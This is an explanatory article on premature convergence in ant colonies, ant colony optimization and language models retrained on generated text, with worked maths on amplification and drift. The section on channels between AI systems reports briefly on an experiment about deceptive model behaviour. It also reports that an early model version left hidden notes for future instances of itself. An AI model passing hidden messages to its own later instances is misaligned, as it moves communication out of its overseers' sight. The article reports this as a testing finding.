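# Premature convergence among AI systems that learn from each other's outputs

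## What is premature convergence, and how do AI systems learn from each other's outputs?

Premature convergence is the loss of variety in a population before it has found a good solution. Computer scientists use the term for search programs that settle on a mediocre answer. Something similar happens to animals and may happen to AI systems that learn from each other's outputs.

Argentine ants provide a simple case of premature convergence. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes 18 runs of an experiment in which a long branch was at first the only path from the nest to a food source. After 30 minutes, the experimenters opened a second branch half as long, but the colony stayed on the long one.

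### Two bridges

Some ants leave pheromone, a scented chemical, on the ground as they walk, and tend to go where the scent is stronger. The biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest to a food source with two bridges of equal length. The first ants chose at random, and by chance a few more took one bridge. Its slightly stronger scent drew more ants, who added more pheromone, until the whole colony was using it. When the team repeated the experiment, the colony settled on each bridge about half the time, so the choice did not depend on any quality of the bridge (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006, *Ant Colony Optimization*). The process began with random drift, a change in how common a choice is that comes from sampling luck, and the scent amplified it.

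Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) studied branches of unequal length in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*. Ants that happen to take the short branch both ways get home first, so that branch gets scent from returning ants earlier and attracts the next ants. The colony ends up on the shorter path although no ant has compared the two. This works only if both branches are open from the start. If the short branch opens half an hour late, the long one already has a strong trail, and the short branch's small advantage in travel time cannot make up for it.

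Real ants adapt better than this suggests. In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid and Sumpter gave Argentine ants a maze with many possible routes, then blocked some sections and opened others. The ants adapted, and did so better where they had already laid an exploration scent. Scientific American reports that within an hour of the change, almost 86 percent of one set of colonies had trails along the new shortest route. But the maze was easier to adapt to than the bridge experiment, where the old path stayed open and kept its scent, because barriers closed the maze's old best paths.

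Stagnation, lock-in and premature convergence are different things. *MAX–MIN Ant System* (Stützle and Hoos, 2000) uses "stagnation" for the state in which all ants build the same solution again and again, so that they can no longer find a better one. Lock-in is a state that reinforces itself, so that the population rarely or never leaves it. Premature convergence is a loss of variety when a better solution exists by some standard. The colony with two equal bridges is locked in but loses nothing by it, whereas the colony on the long branch has converged prematurely, because it walks twice as far as it needs to.

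### The same loop as an algorithm

Ant colony optimization (ACO) is a family of search algorithms built on this behavior. Simulated ants build solutions by making random choices. Each possible choice has a number, also called pheromone, that earlier solutions have reinforced, and a higher number makes the choice more likely. The first version, Ant System, dates from the early 1990s. Its standard test was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every town once.

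In an invented example with four towns, A, B, C and D, the roads A–B and C–D are 2 km long, B–C and D–A are 3 km, and A–C and B–D are 4 km. There are three different round trips through all four towns, of 10, 12 and 14 km. Two ants set out from A, and at each town they pick the next unvisited one with a probability proportional to the pheromone on the road. Every road starts with a pheromone value of 1, so all three trips are equally likely in the first round. Practical versions also favor short roads directly.

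Once the ants are home, evaporation reduces all pheromone by a fixed fraction, here one half. Each ant then adds pheromone to the roads it used. The amount is 10 divided by the length of its trip in km, so a shorter trip adds more: 1 for the 10 km trip and 0.83 for the 12 km trip. The next two ants choose using the updated pheromone levels, and the loop repeats. The table gives the chance that an ant builds each trip, calculated for this example.

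| Round trip | Length | First round | Second round, if one ant took the 10 km trip and one the 12 km trip | Second round, if both took the 12 km trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–A | 10 km | 33% | 42% | 14% |
| A–B–D–C–A | 12 km | 33% | 37% | 73% |
| A–C–B–D–A | 14 km | 33% | 21% | 14% |

In the fourth column, the loop works as its designers intended, and the best trip becomes more likely. The last column has a one-in-nine chance of occurring, and that one unlucky round makes the mediocre trip five times as likely as the best one. Ants deposit less for a 12 km trip than for a 10 km trip, but no ant walked the 10 km trip in that round, so it received no deposit.

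Evaporation is meant to limit this sort of damage. Early pheromone values come from mostly random exploration and contain little information, so, as Dorigo and colleagues argued in 2000, they have to fade slowly for the algorithm to move on to better solutions. The new value on a road is the deposits plus (1 − ρ) times the old value, where ρ is the share that evaporates. Ant Colony System, a later version, also multiplies the deposit on the best trip by ρ, which makes the new value a weighted average of the old value and the newest deposit. ρ is then the update strength, which is the weight of the newest round and lies between 0 and 1. Stützle and Hoos instead use ρ for the share that remains.

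### Three channels between AI systems

The ants in these experiments communicate only indirectly. They change their surroundings and other ants react to the change, which biologists call stigmergy. AI systems can influence each other in much the same way, when one takes in text that another has produced. The shared pool is the common stock of these outputs. It is well documented that AI systems take in each other's outputs, but whether the effects follow the same mathematics as the ants' behavior is a separate question.

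The web is the widest channel through which AI systems learn from each other's outputs. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' papers to see what large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on. Early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM (from OpenAI, Meta and Google) all trained on text scraped from the internet, and their collections overlapped heavily. Many included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When developers update a model, they tend to reuse some old data and add newer web pages, which now contain text from many different models. Vu and colleagues describe this cycle as a series of retraining rounds. In each round, every model generates outputs that go online, and every developer trains the next version on a mixture that contains them. Most earlier research on model collapse, the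 loss of quality or variety under repeated training on generated data, had looked only at what happens when a model trains on its own outputs.

Direct evidence for any particular model is scarcer, partly because developers' papers from after 2023 no longer list their training data specifically. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is an exception. It trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding machine-written text. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. This shows that the model was exposed to those answers, but not how much it learned from them.

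Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has reported a clear case of machine-written text visibly affecting a later model. Its 2025 report on the testing of Claude Opus 4 describes an early version that sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company, as if it had a part in the model's training. The name came from an earlier experiment on deceptive behavior in language models. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment, which ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fictional setting, so the model learned to supply the fiction itself. Anthropic attributed this to the dataset's size and its distinctive format, which resembled one from later stages of training, and thought a broader influence on the model's behavior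 very unlikely. The effect was perhaps unusually easy to trace, as bland text in an ordinary format would be much harder to identify as the source.

Developers also train one model on another's outputs deliberately, which is called distillation. To prepare the first training data for its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek had a precursor, R1-Zero, write several solutions to each of thousands of problems. It kept only readable solutions with a correct final answer, and a third model, DeepSeek-V3, then polished the text. Anthropic used a similar method to address the Jones Foods problem, training Claude Opus 4 to respond to the experiment's prompts as an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would have. This removed most of the strange behavior. In distillation, unlike web scraping, somebody chooses what to copy. DeepSeek's filter favors correct answers roughly as larger deposits favor shorter trips in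 ACO, whereas a scraped page may be in the training data only because it was published.

The last channel needs no training. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can read each other's messages, files or notes while they run, and what they read changes what they do next. In Anthropic's tests, an AI agent playing a company employee held long conversations with Claude Opus 4. Outside testers at Apollo Research also found cases of an early version of the model leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself, which is almost literally stigmergy. Both examples are small in scale, and neither shows many agents settling on one answer. But an agent can copy another's work within minutes, whereas influence through retraining has to wait for the next model.

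### How much of the web do models write?

The size of the first channel depends on how much machine-written text there is to scrape. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 and checked them with AI-detection software. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited (95 percent credible interval, 22.9 to 24.4 percent). The share was 32.8 percent among pages only in English and 17.0 percent among pages with no English.

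Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and most of the study's work is correcting for them. The researchers treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false alarm, since hardly any web text came from language models then. Their main detector raised false alarms on 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. They measured misses on collections of text of known origin, where the same detector caught about 72 percent of fully AI-generated English text but only 36 percent of AI text in other languages. The narrow interval accounts for uncertainty in these error rates, but it still depends on how well the test collections represent today's web, and the non-English collection contains text from 2023-era models. The study's known biases mostly push the estimate down. For example, its two detectors tend to miss the same pages, and the statistical model counts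 that agreement as evidence of human authorship.

A second large study, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower number, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew used the same open detector on 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots, but it counted flagged pages without correcting for misses. The missing correction can't explain the whole gap. By a rough calculation, with Pew's false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the detector would have had to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages to flag only 10 percent of pages if the true share were 33 percent. The studies also set different thresholds for a flag and prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of it, while Pew used the full body text of each page.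 It seems safest to say that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text, with more weight on the higher, corrected figure.

AI-generated text is far more common on new pages than on old ones. Pew found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10 to 15 percent of all pages carry a date. The marketing firm Graphite, whose figures appear in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), estimates that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has been roughly level since early 2025. The share across the whole web can still rise while the share of new articles stays level, because each year's pages join a stock that was almost entirely written by humans. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share across the whole archive has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year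 since January 2025.

These numbers don't measure the share of AI text in a model's training data, because developers filter and weight what they scrape. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from the less connected 99 percent of domains, such as the sites of small businesses and local organizations. On the most heavily linked sites, the share was 11.6 percent. A developer who favored well-linked sites would presumably take in less machine-written text than the overall figure suggests.

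### Two kinds of diversity

When systems draw on a shared pool, "less variety" can mean a drop in either of two kinds of diversity, which can move in opposite directions. Within-model diversity is the variety of outputs that one model produces. Between-model diversity is how much the outputs of different models differ.

Suppose people ask two models to suggest a name for a café, and four names, A, B, C and D, are equally good. At first, one model suggests A and B, and the other suggests C and D, each equally often.

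| Situation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Names per model | Overlap between models | Names in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | C, D | 2 | none | 4 |
| Each learns the other's names | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 | complete | 4 |
| Each narrows on its own | A | C | 1 | none | 2 |
| Both settle on A | A | A | 1 | complete | 1 |

If each model learns from the other's outputs and comes to use all four names equally, between-model diversity vanishes and within-model diversity doubles, but customers as a group still hear the same four names. If each model instead narrows to one favorite, within-model diversity falls and the models remain as different as before. Someone who checked only whether the models differ would worry about the first change and miss the second. In experiments by Vu and colleagues, training on other models' outputs could similarly introduce a model to concepts missing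 from its own data while making the models more alike on tasks they shared.

Losing three café names matters because there is no single right name for a café. For a sum or a date, any variety in the final answers consists of errors. If ten models once gave three different results for 17 × 24 and now all give 408, the convergence is an improvement. DeepSeek's filter, which discarded every solution with a wrong result, was meant to produce this kind of agreement. A high rate of agreement among models is therefore not evidence of failure until someone has checked what they agree on and whether a better answer, or a wider range of good ones, was available.

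The answer to that question can change with time. During the first half hour of the late-branch experiment, the long branch was the only way to the food, so the ants were right to take it. It became the wrong route when the short branch opened, but by then the trail was too strong for the colony to leave.

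## How does an ant colony algorithm get stuck?

An ant colony algorithm can get stuck for two reasons. Amplification turns a small lead into a large one, and random drift can eliminate a good choice even without amplification. Both acted in Deneubourg's experiment with equal bridges, but they follow different mathematics and respond differently to remedies. For example, adding ants slows drift a great deal but amplification only a little.

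### How strongly ants follow a lead

Suppose that m₁ ants have crossed the first of two equal bridges and m₂ ants the second. In the model that Goss and colleagues developed, the next ant takes the first bridge with probability

(m₁ + k)^h / [(m₁ + k)^h + (m₂ + k)^h]

The number k sets how many ants have to pass before the trail has much influence, and h sets how sharply ants respond to a difference. According to the 2006 survey by Dorigo and colleagues, simulations fitted the experiments very well when k was about 20 and h was about 2. The table applies the formula with these values to three colonies in which ants have crossed one bridge three times as often as the other.

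| Crossings so far | Leading bridge's share | Probability that the next ant takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 60 and 20 | 75% | 80% |
| 600 and 200 | 75% | 89% |

After 60 crossings against 20, the probability that the next ant takes the leading bridge is 80² / (80² + 40²) = 0.80. This exceeds the bridge's 0.75 share of past crossings, so its share tends to grow. After 6 against 2, the probability is below 0.75, so its share tends to shrink. When the lead is narrow, the leader's share tends to shrink until there have been about 40 crossings in total, or twice k, and to grow after that. Chance therefore has considerable influence on which bridge is ahead when amplification begins.

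The long-run outcome depends on h. With h = 1, the formula describes Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn of red and blue balls and returns it along with a new ball of the same color. With probability 1, the share of red balls settles toward a fixed level, but that level is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

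A particular sequence of r red and b blue draws has probability r! b! / (r + b + 1)!, whatever the order, and there are (r + b)! / (r! b!) such sequences. Their product is 1 / (r + b + 1), so every possible count of red is equally likely after any number of draws. Two bridges with h = 1 and k = 20 correspond to an urn that starts with 20 balls of each color. Both bridges would stay in use forever, and by calculation about 95 percent of such colonies would end up with between 35 and 65 percent of their traffic on the first bridge.

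If h is above 1, then with probability 1 only finitely many ants ever use one of the bridges, and all later ants take the other (Rubin's theorem). In the proof, each bridge has a clock that rings when the bridge gets its next ant. After m ants have used a bridge, the wait for its next ring is random (exponentially distributed), with an average of 1 / (m + k)^h. The bridge whose clock rings first gets the next ant, which reproduces the formula's probabilities exactly.

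With h = 2 and k = 20, the average waits are 1/400, 1/441, 1/484 and so on, which add up to only about 0.05. Each clock would therefore ring infinitely often within a finite time. The two clocks almost surely don't finish at the same moment, so one bridge receives infinitely many ants while the other is still waiting for its next one. With h = 1, the waits are 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 and so on, which add up to infinity, so this doesn't happen. With h below 1, the bridges' shares of the ants even out.

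The theorem shows that h = 1 is a sharp boundary. If ants respond even slightly more than proportionally to scent, the colony will eventually use only one bridge. The theorem assumes that scent never evaporates, and it doesn't predict which bridge the colony will settle on or how soon.

### Amplification in Ant System

Ant System contains a very similar formula. As Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, define it, an ant in town i moves next to town j with a probability proportional to

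(τᵢⱼ)^α × (ηᵢⱼ)^β

Here τᵢⱼ is the pheromone on the road between the towns, and ηᵢⱼ is 1 divided by the road's length, so that ants favor short roads. To get the probability, the algorithm divides this product by the sum of the same products for all towns that the ant has not yet visited. The exponents α and β set how much weight pheromone and length carry. The update is the one from the four-town example in the previous section, with a constant Q in place of the 10. The pheromone on each road becomes

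(1 − ρ) × τᵢⱼ + the sum of Q/L over all ants that used the road

where L is the length of the ant's tour. (The 1996 paper uses ρ for the share that remains, so this version converts it.)

The exponent α has the same role as h. Suppose two equally good roads leave the same town, the colony is so large that chance differences average out, and deposits and evaporation balance. By calculation, a small lead in pheromone then grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(α − 1) each round. With α = 1, the lead doesn't grow. With α = 2 and ρ = 0.1, it grows by 10 percent a round and doubles in about seven rounds. With α = 5 and ρ = 0.5, it triples every round.

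Experiments support this explanation. Dorigo and colleagues tested values of α from 0 to 5, combined with several values of β, on a problem with 30 towns. They ran each combination ten times for up to 2,500 rounds. High values of α quickly led to stagnation on mediocre tours. With low values, the ants kept exploring but found no very good tours, because they made too little use of what earlier ants had learned. Only four combinations reached the shortest known tour, all with α at 0.5 or 1.

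The researchers also tracked how many roads out of each town still had more than a negligible amount of pheromone. In a typical run with α = 5, the average fell to 2 over about 2,500 rounds. A tour uses exactly two roads per town, so by then every ant was walking the same one. In the successful runs, the average stayed above 2.

Stützle and Hoos describe stagnation as very lopsided choices: at every point where an ant has to choose, one option has much more pheromone than the others. An ant touring 30 towns makes 28 real choices after its starting town, since the last town is the only one left. If it takes the favored road 90 percent of the time at each choice, it repeats the whole favored tour only about 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent it repeats the tour about three times in four, and at 99.9 percent almost always. A colony's complete tours can therefore look varied even when most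 of its individual choices are nearly fixed.

Extra weight for the best tour has much the same effect as a high α. In the version of Ant System with "elitist ants", the best tour found so far gets extra pheromone in every round, as if e more ants had walked it. With 30 real ants and e = 30, each road on that tour gets at least as much extra pheromone as all the real ants together could lay on it, even if none of them repeats the tour. On the 30-town problem, Dorigo and colleagues found that a few elitist ants helped the colony find better tours or find them sooner, but too many kept the search close to mediocre tours from early on.

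With these settings, one unlucky round can cause a lasting problem in the four-town example. Both ants took the 12 km trip in the first round, although a 10 km trip existed. The table gives the next ant's probabilities, calculated for this example.

| Setting | Repeats the 12 km trip | Finds the 10 km trip |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, no elitist ants | 73% | 14% |
| α = 1, two elitist ants | 83% | 8% |
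| α = 2, no elitist ants | 92% | 4% |
| α = 2, two elitist ants | 97% | 1% |

An ant colony needs some amplification, because it finds short tours only when good ones attract more ants. In the 1996 experiments, ants that followed pheromone did better than ants that ignored it. A problem can tolerate more amplification when its good solutions resemble the best one. Stützle and Hoos generated thousands of fairly good solutions and compared their objective values, where lower is better, with their distance from the nearest optimal or best-known solution. For six traveling salesman problems the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.63, so searching near a good tour is a sensible way to find a better one. For two randomly generated problems of assigning facilities to locations it was about 0.02, so knowing a good solution was almost no help in finding the best one.

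Christian Blum's 2005 review, *Ant colony optimization*, explains that letting only the best ant of each round deposit pheromone raises the danger of premature convergence, and that using only the best tour found so far raises it further. In practice, algorithms that use either method still beat Ant System if they also have some protection against premature convergence, such as bounds on pheromone.

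### Luck without amplification

Setting α to 1 removes the amplification of chance leads, but luck still never stops moving the pheromone shares. Because of evaporation, the newest round always has the same weight in the update, however old the colony is. In Pólya's urn, which has no evaporation, luck matters less and less, because the thousandth ball can change the shares by no more than about a thousandth.

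In *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, Doerr and Zheng (2019) worked out how fast this happens. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs) are search programs that store a probability for each of many yes-or-no choices. In each round, they generate several solutions, select the μ best and move the probabilities toward them. A simple ant colony algorithm in which only the best ant of each round deposits pheromone is an EDA with μ = 1.

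Take a neutral choice, one that has no effect on the quality of a solution, and let p be the probability of a yes. Selection can't favor either answer, so each of the μ selected solutions contains a yes with probability p, independently of the others. If X of them do, the new probability is

p′ = (1 − ρ)p + ρX/μ

The average of X is μp, so the average of p′ is (1 − ρ)p + ρp = p, and the expected frequency stays constant. But X has a variance of μp(1 − p), so the variance of p′ is (ρ/μ)² times that, or (ρ²/μ)p(1 − p).

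The product p(1 − p) is a natural measure of variety. It is half the probability that two random solutions differ on this choice, and it falls to zero when everyone gives the same answer. Its expected value after the round is the average of p′ minus the average of p′ squared:

p − [p² + (ρ²/μ)p(1 − p)] = (1 − ρ²/μ) × p(1 − p)

Expected variety thus shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ²/μ, in every round, even though the expected frequency stays constant. If a neutral choice starts at p = 0.5, it drifts to "always yes" in half of all runs and to "always no" in the other half. The average over runs remains 0.5, although each run has lost its variety.

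| Selected solutions per round (μ) | Update strength (ρ) | Rounds until expected variety halves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 69 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 6,900 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 69 |

Because ρ is squared, cutting it to a tenth protects variety as much as selecting a hundred times as many solutions. Adding ants helps much less against amplification. In the earlier example with α = 2 and ρ = 0.1, a hundred times as many ants would make the first chance lead about ten times smaller, but at 10 percent growth per round, the lead would make up the difference in about 24 rounds.

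Doerr and Dufay (2022), in *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, proved the shrinking rule for a broader family of algorithms, whose updates can give each solution a different weight. The fraction of expected variety lost per round is the sum of the squared weights, so giving the best solution extra weight also speeds up drift. Suppose the update uses 100 new solutions with ρ = 1. With equal weights, expected variety halves in 69 rounds. If the best solution gets half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, expected variety halves in fewer than three rounds.

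### Choices that matter can drift too

Few choices in a real problem are completely neutral, but many are nearly so. Sudholt and Witt (2018), in *Update Strength in EDAs and ACO*, analyzed a test task in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices and its score is the number of yeses. Two ants each build a solution, and the better one updates the pheromone. Most rounds give no information about any single choice, because the two solutions usually differ by several points on the other choices, and that difference decides the winner. The pheromone for the single choice is then updated toward whichever value the winner happened to have. A choice can affect which ant wins only if the two solutions are tied, or almost tied, on the rest.

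Sudholt and Witt divide the process into biased steps, in which the algorithm learns, and random-walk steps, in which it drifts. By calculation, with 100 choices that all start at p = 0.5, about 11 percent of rounds are biased steps for any given choice, and with 10,000 choices, about 1 percent are. The other rounds are random-walk steps, even though yes is always the better answer. Sudholt and Witt also proved how small ρ has to be for learning to outweigh drift on this task.

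A choice can also be neutral at first but matter later. In another standard test, the score is the number of yeses before the first no, so the fiftieth choice makes no difference until the first 49 are all yes. By then, drift may have removed the yes option. This is a clear case of premature convergence, because the algorithm loses the option before it has any chance to learn its value. Doerr and Zheng point out that on such tasks many choices are effectively neutral for a long time. They suspect this is why one algorithm performed very poorly on a related task when μ was small.

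Doerr and Zheng proved that the expected time until a neutral choice gets stuck is Θ(μ/ρ²) rounds, meaning that it lies between two constant multiples of μ/ρ². For ρ = 1, a choice is stuck once p reaches exactly 0 or 1, after which one answer can never return. A standard approximation from population genetics puts the constant at about 1.4 in this case, so with μ = 100 the choice would get stuck after about 140 rounds on average.

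For ρ below 1, p never reaches 0 or 1, because some of the old value always remains, but the rare answer can still disappear. Suppose its probability has fallen to ρ/(2μ), which is 0.0005 for μ = 100 and ρ = 0.1. The chance that it turns up among the next 100 selected solutions is at most 5 percent. If it doesn't, its probability falls by another 10 percent, and so does its chance in the following round. Over all future rounds, these chances add up to at most one half, so the answer has at least an even chance of never appearing again.

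The theorem assumes that each choice has two options, starts at p = 0.5 and has no effect on quality. It also assumes that the algorithm makes each choice independently, keeps μ and ρ fixed, and uses the stored probabilities without an exponent to amplify them. The proof sets no minimum probability, although the result still gives the time it takes to reach one. In the traveling salesman problem, the choices of road aren't independent, because an ant can't revisit a town. For Ant System on that problem, μ/ρ² is therefore a guide to how drift depends on the settings rather than a prediction.

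The lower bound also holds for choices that affect quality. Doerr and Zheng showed that if yes is never worse than no, the expected time for the probability of yes to fall from one half to one quarter is still at least a constant multiple of μ/ρ². Bad luck takes at least as long to damage a good option as a neutral one. There is no matching upper bound, and an option with a clear advantage may well never fall that far.

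### When the encoding misleads the colony

The average quality of an ant colony algorithm's solutions can fall over time even without bad luck. Blum's review reports this decline in certain algorithms applied to job shop scheduling, the problem of ordering tasks on machines. Blum and Dorigo (2005), in *Search bias in ant colony optimization*, traced such failures to features of the algorithm, such as what the pheromone values represent and how ants build solutions. They call the decline second-order deception. It can arise, for example, when some parts of solutions receive pheromone from more solutions than competing parts do.

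In an invented example, a road has four stretches in a row that cost 1, 2, 2 and 1 to repair, and an ant has to choose two adjacent ones. The pair at either end costs 3 and the middle pair costs 4, so the middle pair is the worst choice. The ant picks one stretch according to pheromone levels, picks an adjacent one the same way, and deposits pheromone on both in inverse proportion to their total cost. Each middle stretch belongs to two of the three possible pairs, and each end stretch to only one. If all stretches start with equal pheromone, a middle stretch collects on average 50 percent more in the first round than an end stretch.

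The extra pheromone makes the middle pair more likely, even though every ant that chooses it leaves a smaller deposit. In a colony so large that luck averages out, the calculated probability of the worst pair climbs from 25 percent toward 54 percent, and the average cost rises from 3.25 to 3.54. Slower evaporation would only delay this. Luck can help, because if one end of the road happens to get ahead of the other, its lead tends to grow, and the colony can still move to one of the low-cost pairs.

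The trouble in this example arises because the two stretches must adjoin, so the middle ones can be part of more solutions. If ants can combine choices freely, no option has this advantage. Blum's review cites a proof that, for problems without such constraints, the expected average quality keeps rising under a version of Ant System that scales each round's deposits to a fixed total.

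## Do models retrained on generated data follow the same mathematics?

The simplest language models follow the same mathematics exactly. If a model is only a table of word frequencies, and each new version takes its frequencies from text the last one generated, a word's frequency drifts just like a neutral choice in an ant colony algorithm. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, drift in roughly the same way, but their training adds further errors, and developers usually select the training data.

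An ant colony algorithm and a language model both store probabilities and produce outputs by sampling from them. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018) classifies ant colony optimization as an estimation-of-distribution algorithm. It describes a series of yes-or-no choices as a road through a row of towns, with two parallel lanes between each town and the next, one for yes and one for no. An ant's route represents a solution, and the pheromone on a lane gives the probability of that answer. A developer follows the same cycle as the colony when they generate text with a model, keep the best of it and train the next model on the result.

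| Ant colony algorithm | Retraining | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Pheromone values | Model parameters | Exact for a frequency table, analogy for a neural network |
| An ant's solution | A generated output | Exact, since both are random samples |
| Pheromone deposit | Training on outputs | Exact if training only counts frequencies, otherwise analogy |
| Update strength ρ | Weight of the newest outputs in the new model | Exact for a frequency table |
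| Exponent α | 1 divided by the sampling temperature | Exact for a single choice |
| Solution quality | Filter or reward | Theorems, for idealized training |

Sampling temperature controls how closely a model's outputs follow the probabilities it has learned. At temperature T, the model picks an option of learned probability p with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), so 1/T plays the same role as α in the ant model. At T = 1, the outputs match the learned probabilities. At T = 0.8, the exponent is 1.25, and common options become more common. If a model gives one of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, and each successor learns only from its predecessor's outputs at T = 0.8, the calculated share of that answer rises to 78 percent in five rounds and 98 percent in ten. This happens even with unlimited outputs, so it is amplification rather than drift.

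### The exact case

In the frequency-table model at T = 1, each version generates n words, and the next version gives each word a probability equal to its share of those n words. Each word is drawn independently, so this is the drift process from the previous section with ρ = 1 and μ = n. Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem and adds that the drift disappears as the amount of text approaches infinity.

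Real bodies of text are large, so the frequencies of common words drift extremely slowly. With a million words per round, expected variety takes about 693,000 rounds to halve. Rare words are far more likely to disappear. A word that appears once in a million words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next million, and if it is absent, no later model can produce it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how likely a word is to survive repeated retraining. A word that occurred c times in the original text is still in use after k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−cg), where g depends only on k and lies between 1/k and 3/k. For rare words, the true probability is very close to this bound. The table gives values calculated from the bound.

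| Occurrences in the original text | Still in use after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The number of rounds a word is likely to last grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the text, not to its share of the text. A larger text therefore protects a rare word only if it contains more copies of it. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words and phrases could take a very large number of rounds to disappear if training comes close to simply matching frequencies.

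They also tested models that choose each word based on the few words before it, which is a step closer to real language. They started with Wikipedia text and generated a million words or word pieces per round. The bounds, which they had proved only for single-word frequencies, still closely matched the number of distinct words that survived.

Similar theorems cover models that produce numbers. If a model fits a bell curve to n numbers, generates n new ones from the curve and keeps repeating the process, the width of the curve shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n. Ott (2025) extended such results to linear regression in *Context Collapse* and found that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or old data stay in use, a remedy that a later section examines.

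### From word counts to neural networks

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with work published in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model only on its predecessor's outputs, and the rare parts of the original data disappeared over several rounds. This happened in language models and in simpler models that generate images or numbers. According to Ott's summary of their findings, average performance can look stable early on, while rare content is already being lost. Later, the outputs become narrower and less accurate.

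*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error used to explain model collapse, and only the first is drift, the chance variation that comes from a finite sample. The second is that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the third is that training may not find the best version the model could represent. These last two would remain even with unlimited data, and the drift theorems don't cover them.

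*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) helps separate these errors from drift. It compared trained networks with the Wright–Fisher prediction and found that their behavior matches drift plus a measurable bias. Networks that generate sequences assign some probability to items they have never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but also kept false items in circulation.

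*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained models that choose each word based on the two before it, using the text of *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. It compared the loss of rare words with a drift prediction that had no adjustable parameters, and attributed collapse in these models to sampling. But OPT-125m, a small neural language model already trained on other text, lost more than drift predicts in the first round and less in later ones. If that pattern is general, an experiment with a single round would overstate the long-run rate of loss.

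Drift thus seems a good baseline for how fast rare content disappears, but a neural network can lose it faster or more slowly. The networks in these tests were tiny by current standards, so the table above is not a sound basis for forecasting how a leading model would behave.

### Selection by users

In practice, people often choose among a model's outputs, which the discussion so far has left out. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains the ones that users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when each new model trains on such picks.

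In their setup, the model generates K outputs, and the user picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The reward r(x) is a number that expresses how much users like x. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs. If K is very large, the new probability of x is

(old probability of x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's outputs)

An output's share therefore grows if its e^r is above the average, however rare the output is. The ratio between the shares of two outputs with the same reward stays constant, as it does for two equally good roads in an infinitely large colony with α = 1.

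Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r divided by its highest possible value. Quality improves fastest when the outputs differ a lot in quality, and the improvement reduces those differences. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

Suppose that users see two captions at a time, and that one caption, with an initial share of 10 percent, wins three times out of four against any other. Its share grows to 51 percent after five rounds and 95 percent after ten. If two equally popular captions both had this advantage over the rest and started at 9 and 1 percent, they would end at 90 and 10 percent.

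The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns it perfectly from unlimited outputs. It also assumes that the reward never changes and that the first model has some chance of producing a top-reward output. With unlimited outputs, the best output always turns up, so an unlucky round like the one in the four-town example can't happen. The theorem therefore doesn't show how likely real systems are to lose their best outputs by chance. Selection also can't find an output that the first model had no chance of producing, however good that output is.

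When the number of outputs is limited, drift also acts on the options that remain after selection. Selection affects the two popular captions equally, so chance will eventually remove one of them. This follows from combining the two models of the process, but Ferbach and colleagues don't prove it.

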